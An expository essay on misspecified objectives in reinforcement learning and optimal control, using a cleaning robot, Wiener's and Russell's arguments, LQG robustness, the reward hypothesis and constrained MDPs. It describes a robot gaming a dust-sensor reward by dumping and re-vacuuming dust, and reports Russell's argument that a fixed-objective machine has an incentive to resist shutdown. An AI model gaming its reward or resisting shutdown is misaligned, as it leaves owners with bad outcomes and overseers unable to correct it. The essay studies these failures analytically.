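# Misspecified Objectives in Classical Reinforcement Learning and Control

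## Machines that optimise a written objective

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Optimal control, an older branch of engineering, chooses the inputs to a physical system to keep a numerical cost as low as possible. In both fields, a person defines the reward or cost in a formula or a few lines of code, and a machine looks for the behaviour that scores best. The objective is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the way its author wanted, and a machine that optimises it can then score perfectly while leaving the author worse off than before.

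### A cleaning robot as a decision process

A robot that vacuums one room is an *agent*, and the room and its contents are its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which here is either a dirty floor or a clean one. The robot then takes one of three *actions*. It can vacuum, wait, or empty its dust bag where it stands. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "vacuum if the floor is dirty, otherwise wait". After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the designer connects the reward to a dust sensor in the intake, so that the robot gets 1 point whenever a pass picks up dust and 0 otherwise.

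The *return* is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return from that step on is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for having it. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the robot runs for ever (provided the rewards themselves are bounded), and the agent gains by reaching its goal sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 means a horizon of about two seconds,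 which is short for anything to do with housework. So the discount factor is part of the objective, and a designer can get it wrong while getting every reward right.

Together these pieces make a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A survey that happens to share Murphy's main title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states, here dirty and clean.
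- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A pass over a dirty floor might leave it clean nine times in ten.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The basic model also assumes that the agent sees the true state, whereas a real robot has only its sensor readings. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Control engineers call the environment the *plant* and the agent the *controller*, and they minimise a *cost* instead of maximising a reward. Putting a minus sign in front of the cost turns one problem into the other. The designer can specify what they want only through $R$ (or the cost) and $\gamma$.

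### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) calls this arrangement the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He traces it to a long tradition of thought about rational action. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld introduced probability, so that the rational act is the one with the highest expected value, and Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with an inner quantity, utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, for instance) acts as if maximising expected utility. Early AI researchers based their definition of intelligence on this idea, so that a machine counts as intelligent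 to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

Reinforcement learning is one of several disciplines that share this pattern, though they developed largely separately. The cleaning robot can illustrate the pattern.

| Field | What a person writes down | What the machine or analyst finds | Cleaning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A cost for each action and a test for the goal | The cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal | The shortest route through every room |
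| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and a discount factor | The policy with the highest expected return | When to vacuum and when to wait |
| Control | A cost function | The inputs with the lowest total cost | Motor currents that hold the robot to its route on little battery |
| Operations research | A reward for each possible plan | The best plan | Which of fifty robots cleans which floor tonight |
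| Economics | A utility, welfare or profit function | The choice that maximises it | How many robots a cleaning firm should buy |

Statisticians, who minimise an expected loss, also belong on the list. Economists fit slightly less well, because a utility function often describes what people already want rather than an objective given to a machine, but the mathematics is the same. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the standard model as a pillar of twentieth-century technology, which seems fair. Methods that learn the reward from people, including some that train modern language models, change the source of the formula but leave the optimisation that follows much the same.

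Many of the model's famous successes came in games. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie at Go in 2017, and in both games the rulebook supplies the objective. Outside games, people have to choose the objective, and the optimiser doesn't help them do so. Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal. For example, a self-driving car will go to whatever address its passenger enters, and making it a better driver will not lead it to refuse street numbers divisible by 17.

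### Stated and intended objectives

The dust-sensor reward favours a robot that dumps out its dust and vacuums it up again. If a pass always succeeds, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the floor starts dirty, a robot that vacuums once and then waits collects a single point, so its return is 1. A robot that vacuums, empties its bag onto the floor, and repeats this forever collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. The second policy has the higher return for any discount factor above zero.

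The designer presumably wanted a clean floor, and a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the floor clean comes closer to that. Under this second formula, the robot that vacuums once and waits has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while the robot that keeps emptying its bag still has 5.26, so the two policies rank in the opposite order from the first formula.

The *stated objective* is the reward or cost that the computer actually calculates, here the count of dust pickups. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the designer's preferences over outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the approximation that the agent optimises. In that notation the stated objective is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the intended one, so that for some pair of outcomes $o_1$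 and $o_2$,

$$r^*(o_1) > r^*(o_2) \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{r}(o_1) \le \hat{r}(o_2).$$

The "or equal" matters because when a designer forgets something altogether, the written objective usually scores the better and worse outcomes equally, so optimising it does not favour the better one. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) states the same standard in positive terms: a human-aligned reward function faithfully reflects the intended preferences over trajectories (whole courses of events).

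Reward functions should be compared by how they rank policies, because the size of the rewards means little on its own. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and redistribution of reward among the possible next states of an action. Potential shaping adds intermediate rewards in a way that leaves the order of policies unchanged, and the redistribution must keep the action's expected reward the same.

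Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. For example, one reward function might give a cleaning robot 0.9 for every pass over a dirty floor, while another gives 1 for every pass that succeeds. If nine in ten passes succeed, the two give the same average reward and rank all policies the same way. In a house with deep carpet, where half the passes fail, the first still gives 0.9 per pass but the second averages 0.5, so they can rank policies differently. A reward function that is correct in the laboratory or the simulator may therefore be misspecified in the house.

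The intended objective is partly an idealisation, because the robot's owner also wants quiet at night and an unharmed cat, and may not think of either until the robot violates one of these wishes. A misspecified objective does damage only if the machine can reach the outcomes that the objective ranks wrongly. If the robot could not empty its own bag, the same faulty dust-sensor reward would be adequate, since the best remaining policy would be to vacuum once and stop.

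### Wiener's argument about time

In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes the draft. Wiener made the argument more fully in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed in May 1960.

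In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was the checkers program. The simplest such programs scored each legal move by a weighted sum of features, such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the highest-scoring move. Learning programs also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights towards those that went with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

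Wiener then argues that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so criticism may come too late to correct anything. A switch to stop the machine is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. He concludes that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

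Two of his examples became well known. In the first, a military machine learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It cannot learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive, so it has to train on a war game with artificial rules for victory. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. In the second, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

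The factory is the more instructive case because the harm doesn't depend on a computer's speed. Six months is ample time to stop a production line, but the owner has no report on unsold stock. The argument therefore depends on two failures occurring together, an objective that ranks outcomes wrongly and a correction that arrives after the harm, either because the machine is quick or because the news is slow. Weekly stock figures would have limited the loss to one week's bottles. In the war game, faster reporting would not help, because there is no chance to correct the objective after its first real test.

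A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener made the role of feedback explicit. People usually get what they want by checking progress against intermediate goals and turning back when it goes badly. They lose that protection if the feedback is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Fail-safe devices help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. The cleaning robot supports his further point that a partial view of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past only because machines were too weak to act on it thoroughly.

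Wiener liked to make the case with stories about magic, above all W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. The more familiar comparison is with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. He got exactly the objective he had stated, so his food turned to gold too. In Ovid's version, Midas notices the problem in time, and the god lets him wash the gift away in a river.

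### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener relied on. He replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.

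Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, which answers the part of Wiener's article that compares them to clever slaves who end up governing their masters. But a robot that tips dust onto the carpet does fit Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions. The tipping follows from the reward and rules the designer supplied, though the designer never wanted it and may not learn of it until someone looks at the carpet. The phrase "intentions as specified" conflates what the programmer wanted with what the programmer wrote. Wiener's worry about wrong purposes and late corrections is about the gap between the two, and doesn't depend on machines rebelling. In a 1952 paper, in a passage Samuel (1981) quotes in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener had already located the danger in a material embodiment of our own stupidities, with no independent will behind it.

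The claim that a machine outputs only what someone put into it is also ambiguous. It is true in the sense that the best policy follows mathematically from the states, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor that someone has written down. But people do not know all the consequences of what they write. If they did, they would not need the optimiser, and nobody could have learned anything about checkers from Samuel's own program.

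Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI neither a myth nor a threat to man, and he held to that view in 1981, judging that Wiener's fears had turned out largely unjustified. That judgement is hard to dispute for the intervening twenty years, but it has less bearing on Wiener's argument. The argument applied only to machines that act faster than their owners can follow, over a wide enough range to make an error in the objective harmful, and few machines of the 1960s and 1970s met that condition.

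### The fixed objective as the design error

Russell thinks the fault lies in the standard model itself, so he disagrees with responding to Wiener by writing better objectives. In *If We Succeed* he calls the model a mistake, despite its achievements, and earlier, in the 2019 article, he called it "simply bad engineering".

Russell starts from the definition of intelligence that AI borrowed, which calls a person rational for pursuing fixed ends. This makes sense for people because their ends are their own, but a machine is supposed to pursue our ends, which are in our heads and which no designer can write down in full. Russell argues that once there is a significant chance that the written objective differs from the real one, it is irrational for people to deploy a machine that treats the written one as final. He finds it odd that the field took so long to see this. In the 1980s, AI researchers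 accepted that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective, even for problems like recommending medical treatments, where the preferences of the patient, family and hospital are plainly not known at the outset.

On this view, greater capability does not help and may hurt. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would surely understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that it may understand this and carry on anyway. In an MDP, the fact that emptying the dust bag will upset the owner belongs in the transition function $P$, because it describes the result of an action. Unless the owner's annoyance also appears in the reward function $R$, a robot that learns this fact has no reason to change its policy.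 Russell adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it will not achieve the objective if it is off. If so, Wiener's problem gets worse, because people would be slow to notice the error and the machine would also resist the correction.

One objection to Russell's charge is that engineers do not treat objectives as final. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* notes that even experts commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error. For example, they might run a robot vacuum, find dust on the carpet and rewrite the reward. The objective stays fixed during each run, but a person can revise it between runs. Much ordinary engineering works this way, so Russell's charge looks too strong for a vacuum cleaner. It is much more convincing where a single run can do irreversible harm, or where the machine can interfere with the revisions.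 Russell accepts that the standard model is sound in the special case where people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. Chess meets this condition. Whether a household robot meets it depends on everything the robot can do in that house and how much of that its designer anticipated.

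## Writing the objective as a cost or a reward

A control engineer usually starts from wishes in words. Suppose the cleaning robot is 10 centimetres to one side of the line it should follow. Its owner wants it back on the line quickly, but hard corrections drain the battery and wear out the motors. The standard way to turn these wishes into a formula is to square the error, square the effort, give each a weight, and add everything up over time. If $x(t)$ is the distance from the line and $u(t)$ is the correction at step $t$, the cost is

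$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( q\,x(t)^2 + r\,u(t)^2 \right).$$

Squaring makes one error of 10 centimetres as bad as a hundred errors of 1 centimetre, and the owner may not consider them equally bad. Engineers use squares mostly because the resulting problem is easy to solve. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* acknowledges that a quadratic cost is rarely the true design objective. It adds that the true objective often has no mathematical expression, and that when it does, the optimal controller is usually almost impossible to compute.

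### The optimal correction

Suppose each correction simply adds to the robot's position, so that $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$. Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and correction, which quadruples the cost, so the lowest achievable cost from $x$ must have the form $p x^2$ for some number $p$. That cost is also the cost of one step plus the lowest cost from wherever the step leads:

$$p x^2 = \min_u \left[\, q x^2 + r u^2 + p\,(x+u)^2 \,\right].$$

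Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + p(x+u) = 0$, or

$$u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{p}{p+r}.$$

Putting this $u$ back into the equation leaves $p^2 - qp - qr = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$p = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}.$$

This is the one-variable case of the *Riccati equation*, which engineers solve by computer when there are many variables and the weights $q$ and $r$ become matrices. The number $k$ is the *gain*, the share of the error that the robot corrects at each step. It depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $q$. With $q = 1$ and a starting error of 10, the results are:

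| Effort weight $r$ | Gain $k$ | First move | Error after it | Steps until the error is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 24 |

All three controllers are optimal. Choosing between them means deciding how many squared centimetres of error a unit of squared effort is worth, and few people know that in advance. The textbook's advice is to solve the problem for a range of weights, simulate each controller, and keep the one whose response comes closest to the design goals. If the robot moves too fast, for example, the engineer adds a penalty on squared velocity and solves again. The engineer tunes the weights and applies the intended objective when judging the simulated response.

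### A limit that the cost omits

Now suppose the motors can move the robot at most 3 centimetres per step, and the cost does not include this limit. With $r = 0.01$ the controller commands a move of 9.9 centimetres and the robot moves 3. The errors are 10, 7, 4, 1 and then 0.01 centimetres, and the total cost is about 166 instead of the predicted 101 or so. With $r = 1$ the robot makes the same first two moves, although the predicted behaviour for the two settings was very different. Only the controller with $r = 100$ stays within the limit and behaves as predicted.

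The harm is mild here because the error does not grow on its own while the robot corrects it. In other plants it does. If $x(t+1) = 1.5\,x(t) + u(t)$, the error grows by half at every step unless something corrects it. Starting from an error of 10, applying the largest possible correction at every step still gives errors of 12, 15 and then 19.5. The quadratic calculation predicts a return to zero for any positive weights the engineer picks, but no controller can recover from an error above 6. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* warns of this case, but adds that designers often want to run an actuator at its limit because this usually gives the fastest response.

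A common remedy is to raise $r$ until the commands fit. To limit the first move to 3 from a starting error of 10, the gain must be 0.3, which takes an $r$ of about 7.8. But the robot then makes smaller moves at every distance. Its errors run 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4, so after four moves it is much further from the line than the robot that hit its limit. A starting error of 20 would still produce a command over the limit. The weight $r$ penalises all effort, whereas a physical limit only rules out commands above a certain size. The engineer can state the limit directly by minimising the original cost subject to $|u| \le 3$. *Model predictive control* routinely does this, solving a new constrained problem at every step.

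### Kalman's inverse problem

Finding $r = 7.8$ meant running the usual calculation backwards, from a gain to a cost. For this robot the formulas above combine into

$$\frac{r}{q} = \frac{1-k}{k^2},$$

so every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some choice of weights. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked the general question: given a linear feedback law, for which quadratic costs, if any, is it optimal? For plants with one input, he found a test that a stabilising law must pass. Roughly, the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Many laws pass it, good and bad.

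The test does exclude some feedback laws. Gains between 1 and 2 also bring the robot's error to zero, overshooting the line each time, but no positive $q$ and $r$ make them optimal. This restriction disappears if the cost may contain a product of error and effort. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that with such a term every linear feedback law that uses only the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the one-variable case, the cost $(u + kx)^2$ is never negative and is zero when $u = -kx$, so that law is optimal for any $k$. With $k = 2.5$, for example, the cost is zero even though the robot swings from one side of the line to the other and ends up 50% farther from it each time.

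Calling a controller optimal does little to recommend it unless someone has justified the cost function. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) examined quadratic costs for keeping an industrial plant near a steady state. They concluded that such control is usually infeasible and can have serious defects when it is feasible.

### Doyle's counterexample

One defect they had in mind concerns the *stability margin*, which is how far the real plant can differ from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable. Suppose the robot's motors deliver $m$ times the correction they are commanded to make. The error then shrinks as long as $mk$ is below 2. An optimal $k$ is below 1, so the error shrinks even if the motors are twice as strong as the model assumes. The optimal controller has this margin even though the cost contains no term for motor strength.

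Something similar holds for a large class of continuous-time systems, provided the controller measures every state variable exactly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit P. K. Wong's 1975 MIT thesis with showing that the gain in any input channel can fall by half or rise without limit, even in all channels at once. A year after the thesis, Safonov and Michael Athans added a matching tolerance of 60 degrees of phase for timing errors. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this robustness to the inequality behind Kalman's test.

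Real controllers seldom measure every variable. The usual design of the time, *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and feeds the estimates into the same optimal gain. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost. Yet early attempts to apply it went badly. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

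In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margin at all. His counterexample has two state variables, of which the controller measures only one:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $w$ is a disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1, and $m$ is the strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be exactly 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal feedback multiplies the sum of the two estimates by $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, and the filter corrects each estimate by $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the gap between the measurement and its prediction. A fourth-degree polynomial determines whether the whole loop is stable. All its coefficients must be positive, and the last one is $1 + (1-m)\,df$. The loop is therefore unstable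 whenever

$$m \ge 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

When $q = \sigma = 1$, an actuator about 6% stronger than the one in the model makes the system unstable, and when both are 10,000, an excess of one part in ten thousand is enough. No choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ gives an upper margin greater than one sixteenth. If the controller could measure both state variables, the same gain $f$ would keep the system stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, with no upper limit. When $q = 1$, $2/f$ is 0.47.

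The LQG cost averages over disturbances and measurement noise but treats the model as certain, so a controller can be optimal under this cost and still be useless on a plant with $m = 1.06$. Engineers want a system to tolerate an actuator slightly stronger than the model assumes, so the objective is misspecified even though every term in the formula is reasonable. The counterexample shows that a designer has to check the margin of each LQG controller, not that these controllers are usually fragile. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which later developed into loop transfer recovery. The designer gives the optimiser false noise statistics and accepts a higher original cost in exchange for a controller that tolerates errors in the model.

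*Robust control* made model error part of the problem statement. The designer specifies a set of possible plants, such as all those with $m$ from 0.8 to 1.2, and looks for a controller that is stable on all of them. A central tool is the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a loop stays stable if the total amplification around it, including model error, is below one at every frequency. According to Safonov and Fan, George Zames introduced H-infinity control in 1981. This method minimises the worst amplification over all frequencies, whereas LQG minimises an average. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which measures how much simultaneous error in several separate parts of a plant a controller can tolerate.

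People still have to choose the weights. In a later paper on H-infinity methods, Doyle and his co-authors combine the physical plant and all the weighting functions into one "generalized plant", which their derivation takes as given. A robust controller tolerates the model errors that someone has described, but it does not protect against a cost that omits something the owner cares about, because that cost is wrong for every plant the controller is designed to handle.

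### The reward hypothesis

A reward function need not be quadratic, because it can assign any number to any state and action, but the objective is still a single number summed over time. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward function can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

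- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
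- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event $t$ before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and they give every whole history a utility $u$. In a sense that already settles the matter, because the reward at each step could be the change in $u$. But working out that change might require remembering everything that has happened since the start. The fifth condition makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest event alone, because the utility of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ then splits into

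$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

A reward of this kind is a *Markov reward*. The discount factor may differ between events, whereas the usual formula uses a single $\gamma$.

People dispute some of these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. Take an owner who says that no amount of clean floor would justify any risk to the cat. Continuity requires that a cleaner floor exactly offset some probability of injury, however small, which this owner denies. The owner arguably accepted such a risk by buying the robot. That seems right about most owners most of the time, but a similar argument is less convincing for goals like justice and mercy, which Bowling and colleagues mention as a standard example of values that people may be unable to rank.

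They also address the objection that real people violate these conditions all the time. Their answer is to separate goals from behaviour. Psychologists have shown that people choose inconsistently, but someone can state a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less help to a designer who has to find out what the goal is by watching or asking people.

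### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall and has two brushes, one bristle and one rubber. The owner wants it to use a different brush in each room so that the brushes wear evenly, but doesn't mind which goes where. If the state records only the room, no reward function can express this preference. If using bristle in the kitchen and rubber in the hall is optimal, and the reverse is too, then either brush is optimal in either room, so using bristle in both rooms is also optimal.

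Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the abstract version of this example, along with the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. They considered three ways for a designer to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. Each can describe tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

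Part of the difficulty comes from requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. If the owner objects only to using rubber in both rooms, a slightly lower reward for rubber ranks that policy last, but it ranks the three acceptable policies unequally. No reward makes those three exactly equal and the fourth worse.

Adding more history to the state often solves the problem. If the robot's state includes the brush it used last, a reward for switching brushes between rooms does what the owner wants. Goals that involve risk can also require this. For example, an agent that should keep its total reward steady from run to run must know how much reward it has collected so far. These impossibility results are therefore mostly about what the reward function can depend on, and a designer who encounters one should first check the state description.

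Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether any reward function can express a given task. In a known, finite environment, a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights given by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or prove that none exist, in polynomial time. The designer needs the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and someone who had both for a household robot would have little need for a reward function. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward function works in all of them. A manufacturer that ships one reward function to a thousand homes can have this problem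 even if it could have written a correct one for each home.

### Penalties and constraints

Many wishes come as limits: at most 3 centimetres per step, or no vacuuming that wakes the baby. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps them separate from the main reward. It has one reward $r_0$ to maximise and further rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each with a threshold:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_0\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i\Big] \ge \theta_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

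The shortcut of multiplying each extra reward by a weight and adding it to $r_0$ can fail. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why with a two-state example, adapted here to the cleaning robot. The family is at home three nights in four. Vacuuming earns 1 point on any night, but it disturbs the family if they are home, and they will tolerate that on at most one night in four on average. The best policy is to vacuum whenever they are out and, when they are home, to vacuum with probability one third. It averages 0.5 points a night. The best permitted policy that always takes the same action in the same state vacuums only when they are out, and averages 0.25.

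If a penalty $\lambda$ for each disturbed night replaces the limit, vacuuming with the family at home is worth $1 - \lambda$. The robot vacuums every night if $\lambda < 1$ and never vacuums while the family is home if $\lambda > 1$. If $\lambda = 1$, every rate of disturbance scores the same, so the optimiser may return any of them. No penalty singles out the policy the family wants. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that no stationary reward function can formulate a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones.

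The family's preferences violate independence, one of the five conditions above. They prefer being left in peace to being disturbed on half of all nights, since half is over the limit. But if each option is mixed equally with a policy of total peace, the second disturbs them on only one night in four, which is within the limit and leaves the floor cleaner, so their preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained problems can fall outside the reward hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that nobody's annoyance really jumps at exactly 25%, and that the limit crudely approximates a smooth dislike of noise. That may well be true for a family, but it is much less plausible for a legal emissions limit or a device with a fixed amount of memory.

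The same problem arises without any randomness. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is 0.87. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for any $c$ above 1, where $\sin x$ is 0 and the objective is higher than it needs to be. The curve of achievable trade-offs between $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ bulges away from the origin, so minimising a weighted sum can reach only its two ends. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the curve never bulges this way, a penalty with the right weight has the constrained solution among its optima.

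Someone still has to find the right penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network that could keep at most half of its connections. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method needs one. They also point out that an outsider can check a stated limit, and this accountability seems to me at least as important as the mathematics. If a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe answers but turns this requirement into a penalty, training may accept a few unsafe answers in exchange for a little more helpfulness. Lowering the penalty weight relaxes the requirement further, and this looks like routine tuning in the records.

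One constrained method, the Lagrangian approach, uses a penalty whose weight changes during training. The weight rises while the system violates the limit and falls when there is slack. On the cosine problem, this method finds the right answer only if the weight updates are sufficiently damped, so the designer has to tune the update rule, which is a small feedback controller.

Penalties are better for real trade-offs, such as battery use against speed, where a little more of one is worth a little less of the other at any level. A limit would be arbitrary, and the objective would not reward staying well inside it. Constraints suit requirements given as a number that nobody may trade away, but they can be impossible to meet. If a gust pushes a drone outside its permitted corridor, a controller with a hard limit on position may have no permitted action, so engineers often turn limits of this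 kind into steep penalties while keeping the limits on motors hard. The usual constraint in a constrained decision process applies to an average, so a limit of one collision per thousand hours permits collisions. A designer who wants none on any run has to constrain every step.

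## Finding what the objective leaves out

Writing a limit into a problem helps only if the designer knows that the limit matters. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for linear programming, discovered several limits by leaving them out. A linear program maximises or minimises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. The method's first large test, in 1947, was to find the cheapest adequate diet, given 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the answer, which cost $39.69 a year. In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals.

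The blog Conversable Economist quotes a 1990 essay in which Dantzig describes the diet, which had to stay under 1,500 calories a day. He no longer cared about cost, so he maximised the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 and read each day's optimal menu to his wife, Anne, and most of it was plausible.

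| Attempt | Odd item on the menu | What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero | Vinegar stopped counting as a food |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | No limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran a day | No limit on bran | An upper limit on bran |
| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | No limit on molasses, which resembled bran nutritionally | Anne took over |

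Anne put him on a diet of her own, with some ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

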